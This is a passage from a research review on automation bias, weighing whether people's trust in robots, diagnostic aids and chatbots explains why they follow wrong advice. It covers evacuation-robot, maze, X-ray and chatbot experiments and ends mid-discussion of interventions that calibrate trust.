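Suppose, for example, that the chance of switching rises steadily from 20% at a trust rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10. The correlation between trust level and the average switching rate at each level would be 1. But if ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only about 0.2. So the high figures in *Adjust for Trust* do not necessarily conflict with the low ones in Patton's review.

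Trust also may not have caused the switching. A doctor who knows less about a condition may find the AI helpful, rate it highly and change her answer often because she is unsure of herself. Doctors like her would produce a correlation between trust and switching even if only their lack of confidence made them switch. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people how confident they were in their answers, but did not adjust the correlations for confidence.

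The 8% figure shows that high trust was not necessary for these errors, but doctors with "lower" trust did not necessarily distrust the tool, because that category includes everything from deep suspicion to moderate approval.

### Students who distrust AI and use it anyway

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) report a more explicit case of heavy use despite low trust. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but often avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent. AI was always available, and nobody would judge them for asking it. One student, who admitted that AI makes mistakes, said "I use it way more than I probably should". Another called it "terrible at math" but said it was the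 only option for someone stuck at two in the morning.

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently. Eight interviews are too few to establish this in general, but the students' reasons are believable and do not include trust. The student working at two in the morning had no better source available, which is one of the conditions in Alberdi and colleagues' diagram.

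These students described how often they consult AI, but Pal and colleagues did not measure how often they adopted its wrong answers in their own work. A student can ask a chatbot for help with an equation, doubt the answer and work through it herself. The students were also comparing AI with teaching assistants, and someone who trusts AI less than she trusts an expert may still trust it enough to copy its answer.

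### When contrary evidence is easy to see

How strongly trust predicts reliance may depend on how hard it is to check the aid. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people who believed computers make better decisions were only slightly more likely to commit commission errors. In the team's earlier work, such beliefs had strongly predicted whether people followed computer recommendations that contradicted other information. Skitka and colleagues attributed the difference to the fact that all the relevant information had been easy to see in the earlier work. They argued that when information is harder to obtain, attention and effort matter much more than beliefs about computers.

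This makes sense because someone who sees a gauge contradict a computer has to decide which to believe, and her opinion of computers can affect that decision, whereas someone who never looks at the gauge has no conflict to resolve. Trust should therefore predict strong automation bias, in which people override evidence they have seen, better than weak automation bias, in which they do not consult it. But this explanation comes from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. A better test would vary how hard the contrary evidence is to find within a single experiment.

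Skitka's NASA report describes scenario studies in which checking the computer took no effort. In one, 70 students imagined that a cockpit computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. Each time, they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and whether the nearest airport was close.

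The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to 1 (always following the computer). Most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. A similar study of a car warning, with 69 students, also found no average preference. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than seeing them and discounting them.

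This conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The students in the scenarios had exact reliability figures and plenty of time, so discounting the gauges meant ignoring simple arithmetic. The average also hides differences between individuals. In the cockpit scenario, the most common scores were about −0.33 and 0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. Attitudes to computers may explain these leanings, but the only personality measure that correlated significantly with them was closed-mindedness (0.26).

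### The trust that a questionnaire may miss

A defender of the trust view can accept nearly all of this evidence but argue that the questionnaires miss some of the trust people have. Patton cites a count of more than 30 ways to measure trust. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, analysed two trust scales and found that they measured different constructs. A mammogram reader could sincerely give her software a low rating and still act on trust that the scale does not measure.

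Someone who says she distrusts a tool might be unaware of some of her attitudes. Merritt and colleagues tested this idea in 2013 with an X-ray screening task. Participants first completed a questionnaire about their tendency to trust machines and an Implicit Association Test. In this test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and researchers infer a favourable attitude to automation if they are quicker when automation shares a response key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. The questionnaire scores and the implicit attitudes had no significant correlation. When it was unclear how well the automated aid was performing, people with more favourable implicit attitudes trusted it more, even after accounting for their questionnaire scores.

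People may therefore not know why they trust an aid. But implicit attitudes predicted the trust that participants reported, so this is not evidence that someone can state distrust in an aid while acting on hidden trust in it.

A simpler possibility is that researchers ask people how much they trust the aid but not how confident they are in themselves. Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the task by hand. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, summarises the prediction that operators will rely on the system if their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. A mammogram reader who rates the software at four out of ten may still defer to it on dense breast tissue if she rates her own ability there at three. Another who rates it at seven may overrule it because she rates herself at nine.

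Patton's own experiments support this idea. Participants used automation more when they trusted it more and had less self-confidence, both in a simulated warehouse and in a task of detecting hostile ships. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, an experiment in which 529 people played a decision game with an automated assistant, shows how leaving out self-confidence could hide the effect of trust. People who said they were more familiar with the task reported more trust in the assistant but followed its advice less. Familiarity may have raised their self-confidence even more than their trust.

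Someone may rely on an aid she rates poorly because she rates her own ability even lower, but this does not show that she overtrusts the aid. If both ratings are accurate, deferring to it is reasonable, and her occasional errors come from choosing the better of two poor sources. She overtrusts the aid only if she overestimates it, and underestimating herself would lead to the same behaviour.

A single rating also cannot distinguish trust in an aid's alerts from trust in its silence. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens set out to show that false alarms make people less willing to act on alerts, while misses make them less willing to assume that all is well when the aid is silent.

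Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested whether trust predicts reliance with 68 people who monitored simulated drones for possible collisions. Some of the warning aids tended to miss collisions, and others tended to give false alarms. The two kinds of error were made equally noticeable, and they lowered trust by a similar amount but had opposite effects on behaviour. People acted on alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

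Two people could give an aid the same low trust rating, one because it raises false alarms and the other because it misses problems. Only the second would be wary when the aid marks nothing. The mammogram readers who complained about false prompts may have been no warier of unmarked films than readers who did not complain.

In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a talk on the same drone experiment, Yamani (2025) reported that trust statistically accounted for the effect of the aid's errors on whether people acted on alerts, but not for the effect on whether they relied on silence. If general trust has little to do with relying on silence, it is a poor explanation of omission errors. The correlations in Patton's review suggest the opposite, since those for silence were slightly higher than those for alerts and always positive. A questionnaire with separate items about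 alerts and silence might resolve the conflict.

Ratings taken after a session may also be misleading, because people know by then how well they did and may adjust their opinion of the aid to fit what they remember doing. Patton notes an early suggestion by Sheridan that dependence can itself increase trust, because people want to trust what they depend on. In the flight simulation, following wrong directives correlated most strongly (0.66) with agreeing after the session that the aid had let participants "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. This belief may have led them to stop checking, or they may have been accurately describing what they had done.

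*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a 2024 study of face matching, avoided this problem by testing its main hypotheses only with ratings from before participants used the algorithm. But an early rating cannot reflect what people learn later. Asking before every decision, as Srinivasan and Thomason did, is a good compromise, although repeated questions may make people think more about trust. Better timing does not always reveal a link, however. Holland and colleagues also measured trust throughout their experiment and found that it did not change with dependence.

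### How noise can hide a link

Even a questionnaire that asks the right question at the right time will produce some random error, and so will any measure of behaviour. Random error makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Psychologists call the consistency of a measure its reliability, which in this sense has nothing to do with how often an aid is right. A measure with no random error has a reliability of 1, and one that is pure noise has a reliability of 0. The expected correlation is then:

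observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust rating × reliability of the behavioural measure)

If the true correlation between trust and overreliance is 0.5, the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.28. Trust would then appear to account for 8% of the variation in overreliance, when it accounts for 25%.

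A reliability as low as 0.4 is plausible for a count of errors, because experimenters can give participants only a few pieces of wrong advice before the participants become suspicious. If each participant has six chances to err and the correlation between any two responses is 0.1, the count has a reliability of 0.4. With a single chance, as in the Berlin experiments, where the session ended with one wrong diagnosis, the reliability would be 0.1.

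But noise is unlikely to hide a strong link in Patton's review. If the trust ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the behavioural measures 0.4, her average correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.27, or 7% of the variation. A true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.15 only if the behavioural measures had a reliability of about 0.11. That would be very low for a record of how often someone follows an aid over a whole session, which has many more observations than a count of errors.

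The formula also corrects only for random error, so it cannot help when a questionnaire asks about alerts but the behaviour being studied is how people respond when the tool gives no alert.

### Inferring trust from reliance

These are good reasons not to take a low trust rating at face value, but they do not justify assuming that anyone who relies on an aid trusts it. Like the term "demonstrated trust", that assumption leaves no way to test whether trust causes reliance.

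Common terminology makes this mistake easy. *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 driving study, notes that reliance is sometimes called "trust behavior". Ranes and colleagues describe the aviators' use of automation as a behavioural measure of trust, then report that rated trust did not predict it, which they interpret as a gap between belief and behaviour. Someone who took the behavioural measure to be the true one could instead say that the aviators misreported their trust, and no rating could disprove that.

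Researchers use eye movements as a sign of both trust and dependence. In Karpinsky's experiment, participants looked at the automation less as their workload rose. A researcher who took fewer looks as a sign of trust would conclude that they trusted it more, but they rated their trust lower. The extra work is enough to explain why they looked away.

Researchers could look for independent evidence of hidden trust by giving clinicians a questionnaire and a test of implicit attitudes before they used an aid, and selecting those who said they distrusted it. If those with favourable implicit attitudes then followed more of its wrong advice than those with unfavourable ones, hidden trust would be a likely reason, provided the two groups were equally skilled, confident and busy. If both groups followed the wrong advice equally often, their errors would need another explanation.

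## Whether people follow an aid they have reason to distrust

Trust ratings are hard to interpret, so some researchers have tested people more directly, by giving them a reason to distrust a robot or an adviser and watching whether they followed it anyway. Many did, but in most of these experiments it is doubtful either that they distrusted the aid or that following it was an error.

### What a decisive experiment needs

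To show that people can make these errors while distrusting an aid, an experimenter has to establish the distrust before they decide, either by measuring it or by giving them a convincing reason for it. A rating collected afterwards may reflect how the decision turned out. The distrust also has to concern the behavior of the aid that leads to the error. If people err because they assume nothing is wrong when the aid gives no prompt, showing that they distrust its prompts is not enough.

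To test whether people show automation bias toward an aid they distrust, an experimenter must have the aid give wrong advice and give participants access to evidence against it. Otherwise, following the advice would not be automation bias. The experiment also needs an unaided control group. Finally, errors must have negative consequences for participants, who may otherwise follow an aid they distrust just to see what happens.

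### A robot in a smoke-filled building

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

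While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway they had come through with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteers had used earlier.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Wagner et al. (2018) report in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 27 of the 29 volunteers who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not. That leaves two people who did neither, one fewer than in Robinette's count. Most volunteers said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake.

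A supporter of the trust view can reply that nobody measured the volunteers' trust before the alarm. Afterwards, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. But Wagner et al. suspect that the volunteers inferred this from their own behavior, so it is poor evidence for either side. The volunteers may also have thought that a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting could still lead them out of a fire.

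Following the robot may also not have been a mistake. The exit it pointed to was real, and the hallway leading back to the entrance was full of smoke. Someone who knew nothing about the robot might have gone the same way, but the experiment had no group without a robot to test this. The researchers did have the robot direct a few people towards a darkened room blocked by furniture, and some of them went. This was plainly bad advice, but it was also the only situation in which volunteers began to question the robot.

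Many volunteers had not noticed the exit sign. Wagner et al. concede that people who do not realise they have a choice may not be meaningfully trusting the robot. This makes the experiment look more like narrowed attention than misplaced trust. It would be weak automation bias at most, because the volunteers did not weigh the sign against the robot.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some of the other explanations the researchers considered: the volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. *The Development of Overtrust*, a later paper on robots, suggests instead that feeling in danger may increase people's trust in a robot or make them more willing to hand over responsibility to it. This is hard to reconcile with some volunteers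 telling the researchers that they had not felt in immediate danger.

When Wagner et al. simulated a similar evacuation on a computer, far fewer participants followed the robot if it had taken a roundabout route to the meeting room. But the simulated robot asked participants whether they wanted it to guide them to an exit, while the one in the real building only pointed. The question may have made people consider what they knew about the robot.

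### Using a robot again after it has failed

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments that measured both trust and behaviour after a robot had failed. Participants had to find the exit of a virtual maze and could choose to use a robot guide. Those who chose the robot got one that was efficient, one that wandered, or one that led them to a corner and stopped. They then chose whether to use it again in a second maze.

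In the first experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus in each maze. The bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. According to the instructions, people with a slow robot typically earned nothing, while people without one typically earned about 50 cents. So anyone who expected the robot to fail again had a financial reason to go alone. In the second experiment, participants had 60 seconds to escape from a building in a simulated emergency, and were told that about half of people survived without the robot.

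| Participants whose robot had failed in the first maze | Bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Used it again | 42 of 60 (70%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Used it again, among those who said they trusted it | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| Used it again, among those who did not say so | 20 of 36 (56%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |

In these experiments, the 20 people in the bottom row of the bonus column come closest to reliance without trust. In their discussion, Robinette and colleagues describe participants as essentially saying they would use the robot even though they did not trust it.

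This reading has two problems. Participants rated their trust after each maze, so they gave the rating for their second choice only after the robot had failed them again. Some may have trusted it when they chose it and changed their minds later. The researchers also grouped participants who disagreed that they had trusted the robot with those who said trust had played no part in their decision. The latter may have been indifferent rather than distrustful.

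The participants' comments suggest that curiosity was another motive. Of the 20 who used the robot again without reporting trust, 12 said they were curious and only two said the robot did better than they would alone. Wagner et al. later wrote that those who did not trust the robot had kept using it because they considered it better than no guidance, but in the original table of comments, most people who gave that reason said they trusted it. Curiosity can make someone follow a robot without trusting it, but it is unlikely to make a radiologist miss a cancer.

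The mazes also contained no evidence that contradicted the robot, and participants had no map or exit sign to check. They chose whether to use the robot before it had shown them which way to go, so that choice did not involve accepting or rejecting a particular wrong answer.

Participants who did not report trusting the robot relied on it much less in the simulated emergency than when there was no emergency. Robinette and colleagues attribute this to the greater risk, since several participants wrote that they had felt real pressure to get out. This is plausible, but the robot in the emergency also had waving arms and a sign saying it was for emergencies, and the researchers recruited the two groups separately. Even in the emergency, ten participants, about a quarter of those who did not report trust, chose the robot again, and eight of them gave curiosity as the reason.

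### Politeness and obedience

People may comply with a machine for the same social reasons that they comply with a person. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), participants interacted with a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes. The robot then made several unusual requests. Its mistakes lowered participants' ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness but did not seem to have much effect on whether they complied. The kind of request mattered more, including whether its effects could be undone.

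Participants' ratings clearly did not match their behaviour, but the behaviour was not automation bias. A request is not a factual claim, so a participant can carry it out without believing the robot or ignoring evidence. She may assume that the experimenters approve of the request and would not let her do real damage. In that case she trusts the experimenters, and her low opinion of the robot is irrelevant.

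In a study outside the laboratory, Serena Booth sent a robot to a university dormitory to ask people to let it in through a locked door. Robohub reports that across 72 trials, people who felt threatened by the robot were just as likely to help it as those who did not. According to Wagner et al., 15 people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They had a strong reason for distrust and the possible harm was enormous, though researchers learned of their suspicions only in interviews afterwards. Like the participants in Salem's experiment, they were granting a request rather than taking advice.

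*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* reports two studies in which a coach urged participants to keep practising a visual search task after they had asked to stop. Some complied with a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, but people complied less with robots than with a human. Obedience alone therefore probably cannot explain why almost everyone in the smoke-filled building stayed with the robot. It may still explain part of the result, since the volunteers had already agreed to follow the robot once.

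### Advice with a poor reputation

Experiments on advice more closely resemble the case of the mammogram reader. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians with less experience of reading X-rays. The researchers labelled some of the advice as coming from an AI, though human experts had written all of it and made some of it deliberately wrong. The radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. Even so, wrong advice was associated with worse diagnoses under either label.

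So the radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not noticeably protect them. But they could rate the AI somewhat below the other adviser without distrusting it, and a supporter of the trust view can say that they trusted both too much. In addition, Gaube and colleagues compared diagnoses made with wrong advice to those made with correct advice, not to those made without advice. If correct advice helped the doctors, they would do worse with wrong advice even if they ignored all of it.

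In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) gave people a more explicit reason for distrust. Participants in their online experiments received advice from an algorithm on an ethical dilemma. The advice influenced them even when they had learned things about the algorithm that warranted distrust. The researchers concluded from this that people overtrust AI, but the result could equally show that people take advice without trusting its source. The participants also cannot be said to have made an error, because an ethical dilemma has no agreed answer.

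*On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (2017), by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, came closer to removing trust altogether. Across four experiments, people moved their numerical estimates towards advice they considered useless. Overtrust does not easily explain this, because someone who considers advice useless has no reason to trust it. The researchers attributed the effect to anchoring. But participants thought the advice came from people, and shifting an estimate is a smaller step than adopting a wrong diagnosis. The experiments therefore show that distrust does not fully protect people from the influence of advice, but not how often it fails to protect them from a computer's mistakes.

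### When a mistake makes people stop using an aid

Other experiments found that people can be very quick to abandon an aid. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with money at stake. Some participants had first seen how the model performed. It made mistakes but forecast more accurately than the person. Participants who had seen the model's performance, including many who had seen it outperform the person, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it.

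Trust and reliance changed together here, as the trust view predicts. The result does not contradict the robot experiments outright, because Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants a definite alternative to the model. Participants who had lost confidence in it could choose the other forecaster without effort, whereas a mammogram reader who has lost confidence in her software must still search the film herself.

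In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. These people still knew that the algorithm made mistakes, but they had more control, so knowing about an aid's mistakes does not by itself determine whether people use it.

In the spacecraft experiments by Reichenbach and colleagues, as in the mazes, a single failure was enough to make people less willing to follow the aid. Students who had seen it give a wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept another one. Robinette and colleagues found that the kind of failure hardly mattered. In the bonus experiment, 21 of 30 people returned to the robot that had wandered and 21 of 30 to the one that had stopped in a corner. In the emergency, the figures were 15 and 16.

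### Chatbots that give wrong answers

The robots and diagnostic aids in these experiments were new to the people who used them. Most people now get wrong advice from chatbots, which they may have used hundreds of times and know to be fallible. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured trust, checking and errors in 199 people who used a chatbot to answer six factual questions with four options each, such as which single man-eating animal had killed the most people.

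The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, but the researchers prepared its first answer to every question in advance. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants saw the answer on the page and could question the chatbot further, click a button for web search results, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the sites they visited. The researchers paid them £0.10 per question for accuracy.

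After the task, participants rated their trust in chatbots as a source of information. In a logistic regression, a rise of one standard deviation in trust was associated with roughly double the odds of agreeing with the wrong answers. Participants who trusted chatbots more were also much less likely to visit an ordinary website. Both results fit the trust view's predictions, and the task was much like everyday use.

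Right after each question, participants also rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. This rating was a far better predictor than general trust. The coefficients imply the following chances of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer, for an otherwise average user whose first answer was wrong and whose chatbot had a neutral style. "Low" and "easy" mean one standard deviation below the average, and "high" and "hard" mean one above.

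| Trust in chatbots | Question seems easy for the chatbot | Average | Question seems hard for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64% | 21% | 4% |
| Average | 78% | 35% | 8% |
| High | 88% | 53% | 15% |

People with little trust in chatbots would therefore accept most wrong answers to questions they thought a chatbot could handle, while people with a high opinion of chatbots would reject most wrong answers to questions that seemed too hard for one. A questionnaire about chatbots in general would give wrong predictions for both groups. The pattern could explain why someone who sincerely says she distrusts AI still copies its mistakes on questions she thinks it can handle.

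Supporters of the trust view can fairly say that this result supports it. Thinking that a question is easy for the chatbot is close to trusting its answer, so the person in the top left cell has the relevant kind of trust. But supporters can then no longer attribute the errors to a general attitude to the aid, and they need to measure trust in each answer before the person decides. Yazan and colleagues asked about difficulty after each decision, so someone who had just rejected an answer might have called the question hard in order to justify the rejection. That would exaggerate the differences between columns.

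The timing of the general trust rating raises a similar doubt. The researchers describe it as prior trust, but participants gave it at the end, after some had caught the chatbot making mistakes. Catching the mistakes could have lowered their trust, rather than low trust helping them catch the mistakes. A below-average score also does not necessarily mean distrust.

The trusting participants checked less, which is the usual explanation for why trust leads to errors. Surprisingly, though, the number of ordinary websites people visited had no significant relationship to whether they agreed with the wrong answer, and trust predicted agreement even after the model took this number into account. Checking seems to have helped participants little.

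The choice of questions probably explains why. The researchers looked for questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A participant who searched could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the mistake, as well as evidence against it, and had to decide which to believe. Trust is more likely to matter in that situation than when a gauge plainly contradicts a computer and the only difficulty is remembering to check the gauge.

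It is hard to know how many of the errors the chatbot caused, because Yazan and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and some people would have chosen the misleading answer after an ordinary search. They describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and others that did include such a group. People answering medical questions could consult other sources, and those with access to an AI checked less and were less accurate overall than those without it. This makes it more likely that chatbots cause errors even when people can check the answers, but it does not show whether the people who erred trusted the AI.

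The use of other sources varied greatly between people but hardly at all between questions. Eighty-two of the 199 visited ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never did. A habit of checking everything or nothing could affect a person's errors regardless of what they think of a particular answer. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, because they judged that these people had made no meaningful effort. This is a reasonable way to clean up survey data, but it may have removed the people most inclined to save effort, whose errors might have little to do with trust.

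Half the participants used a friendlier chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis, and their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants. Since the analysis took general trust into account, friendliness seems to have influenced people in some other way. It may have made them trust the particular answer more, which the trust scale would have missed, or made disagreeing feel less comfortable. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.03), so the true effect could be much smaller.

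Srinivasan and Thomason avoided the timing problem by collecting trust ratings before each decision, and they also found more errors among more trusting people. Together, the two experiments support the trust view better than the robot studies support the opposing view. Less trusting people still made some errors, but neither experiment provides enough evidence to attribute those errors confidently to the AI.

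### What separates the two groups of results

The experiments that compare trust with behaviour differ so much in design that their headline results are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Distrust established beforehand | Wrong advice | Contrary evidence within reach | Unaided group | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation of a real building, 2016 | Partly: many saw the robot fail | For a few people only | Yes, but many missed it | No | Staged danger |
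| Robinette and colleagues, bonus | Partly: saw it fail | Yes | No | No | Up to $1 |
| Robinette and colleagues, emergency | Partly: saw it fail | Yes | No | No | Simulated death |
| Salem and colleagues | Partly: saw mistakes | No, odd requests | No | No | Some effects irrevocable |
| Gaube and colleagues | Partly: rated AI advice lower | Yes | Yes | No | No real patients |
| Krügel and colleagues | Yes | No agreed answer | No | Not relevant to error | Ethical stakes |
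| Schultze and colleagues | Yes, but of human advice | Useless advice | Own estimate | Own estimate | A worse estimate |
| Yazan and colleagues | No: rated trust afterwards | Yes | Yes, but conflicting | No | £0.10 per question |

The chatbot experiment would need the fewest changes to become a decisive test. Researchers could ask participants how likely the chatbot was to get each question right before showing them its answer, and have another group answer the same questions using only web search. If people who expected the chatbot to be wrong still chose its wrong answers more often than the web search group did, trust would not be necessary for the error.

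In the existing results, whether people follow an aid seems to depend more on which tasks they distrust it with than on how much they distrust it. The volunteers in the smoke-filled building had seen the robot get lost on the way to a meeting, and almost all of them still followed it. They began to doubt it when it made obvious errors during the evacuation. Participants in the chatbot experiment rejected wrong answers mainly when they thought the question was beyond the chatbot. The students in the Berlin experiment who had seen an aid miss alarms became more careful about its alarms, but not about its diagnoses.

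It also matters whether people stop to choose. Dietvorst's participants had to pick one of two forecasters, and participants in the simulated evacuation were asked directly whether to follow the robot. In both cases, a bad experience reduced reliance. In the real building, nobody asked the volunteers to choose, and many never saw the alternative. A mammogram reader is in a similar position when the software leaves a film unmarked. Nobody asks her whether she believes the film is clear, so she may never think of the doubts she would readily express on a questionnaire.

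Having to choose explicitly did not stop most people in the bonus maze from going back to a robot that had failed them. But they had other reasons to go back, and a mistake cost them at most a dollar.

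## What follows for interventions that calibrate trust

If some automation bias does not depend on trust, an intervention can correct a person's trust in an aid and still leave some of her errors in place. Suppose a hospital teaches its mammogram readers how often their software misses a cancer. A reader who relied on the software to mark cancers because she overrated it should now miss fewer of them. But if she was saving effort, or had stopped taking in what she looked at, she may learn how accurate the software is and still miss as many cancers as before.

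Calibrating trust could still be useful, because some errors probably come from misplaced trust. Others may need two causes at once. For example, an operator might neglect a gauge only because she is busy and also trusts the aid, in which case either a lighter workload or less trust in the aid would prevent the error. Calibrating trust could therefore help even if inattention played a part in every error.

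Calibrating trust can also mean raising it. The students in the flight simulation underestimated how often the aid's directives were correct. Telling them the true figure would have improved their calibration, but it might also have led them to follow more of the wrong directives, since they would still have had to work out which ones were wrong.

### Warnings and sceptical instructions

The simplest way to make people less trusting is to warn them before they start. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four small experiments that tested this with 131 people in total. Participants sorted images into two categories. The images were either geometric shapes that followed a hidden rule or pictures that might be real or AI-generated. Participants worked alone in one session and received advice, supposedly from an AI, in a later one. The advice was about 90% accurate at first. The experimenters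 then lowered its accuracy to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks before restoring it to 90%.

The experimenters told everyone that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. They also told one group that some errors would be obvious to a human and that intuition was a useful guide to the others. They advised this group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

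These instructions made little difference to behaviour. The two groups accepted the advice about equally often, and were about equally likely to switch to it when it contradicted the answer they had given alone. Correct advice improved discrimination (d′) by 1.5 in the ordinary group and 1.4 in the sceptical group, a small difference that the analysis suggests was real. Wrong advice reduced d′ by 0.68 in the ordinary group and 0.64 in the sceptical group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sceptical instructions therefore seem to have slightly reduced the benefit of correct advice without clearly protecting people from wrong advice.

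The instructions did not clearly change rated trust either, so comparing the groups cannot show what happens to errors when trust falls. The worsening advice lowered trust in both groups. (According to the abstract trust rose, but according to the results and discussion it fell.) Trust did not clearly recover when the advice improved again, yet participants performed as well with the advice in the last three blocks as in the first three. They apparently went back to using it much as before, although they trusted it less.

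Reminders that AI makes mistakes worked better in the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played clinicians who had to decide whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease, based on whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled each of the 60 samples positive or negative and got ten wrong. All ten had the same 60/40 split between the two colours. Participants saw each sample together with its label, so they could see the evidence against a wrong label.

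In the first experiment, with 175 students, the warning was that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Errors on the samples the AI labelled wrongly | AI, no warning | AI, warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 29% | 13% | not tested |
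| Experiment 2 | about 30% | 17% | not tested |
| Experiment 3 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The warnings changed behaviour in the first two experiments. Vicente and Matute do not compare the groups' trust in either, but they asked participants how often the AI had been wrong. In the first experiment, the unwarned students gave the most accurate estimate (22%, when the true figure was 17%) but followed the most wrong labels. A third group, told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, put the error rate at 35% and followed 20% of the wrong labels. The students told that 20% were wrong put the error rate at 27% but followed only 13% of the wrong labels, although the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant. People's opinions of the AI's accuracy thus do not explain who resisted its mistakes. The warning may have worked by prompting students to look harder at the cells.

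The third experiment poses the biggest problem for attempts to prevent errors by calibrating trust. While the AI was on, the warning made no reliable difference to errors. The warned and unwarned groups also gave almost the same ratings for trust in medical AI, 6.24 and 6.31 out of 9. Most participants in both groups noticed that the AI made mistakes, and those who did estimated its error rate at about 20%, which was close to the true rate. Yet the two groups followed about a third of its wrong labels, on samples that people working alone almost always got right. Correcting their general opinion of the AI would have changed very little, because it was already nearly accurate.

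A defender of the trust view could argue that participants trusted the AI too much specifically on the samples closest to an even split. If so, a warning about AI in general is the wrong remedy. Participants would need to know which kind of sample the AI gets wrong, as the Berlin students knew where their alarm could fail after seeing it fail in training.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped after the AI was switched off. Unwarned participants kept making significantly more errors of the kind the AI had made than people who had never used it, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly (15% and 24%), so this benefit is uncertain.

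Other tests of warnings have also had mixed results. Vicente and Matute describe experiments by Kim and Song in which information about an AI's performance lowered both trust and acceptance of its suggestions, whether it stressed the 80% success rate or the 20% error rate. They also cite Vered and others, whose participants followed wrong recommendations despite hearing about the AI's limitations. According to *Interacting with fallible AI*, a disclaimer shown before a conversation with a chatbot did not change people's attitudes to its answers in one experiment, but a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced overreliance in another. A permanent disclaimer may repeatedly remind people to check, which could reduce errors without changing trust.

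### Changing the assistance to suit the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason used each person's latest trust rating to choose how the AI would help with the next problem, rather than trying to correct trust directly. When the rating was below 5 out of 10, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. When it was above 8, the AI added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong.

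Both additions changed behaviour in the intended direction, for science questions and for doctors' diagnoses. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13–31%. Srinivasan and Thomason do not report whether either addition changed trust. A counter-explanation could make someone doubt one answer without lowering her general opinion of the AI.

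The researchers had simulated the AI's advice in these experiments, so they ran another with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group.

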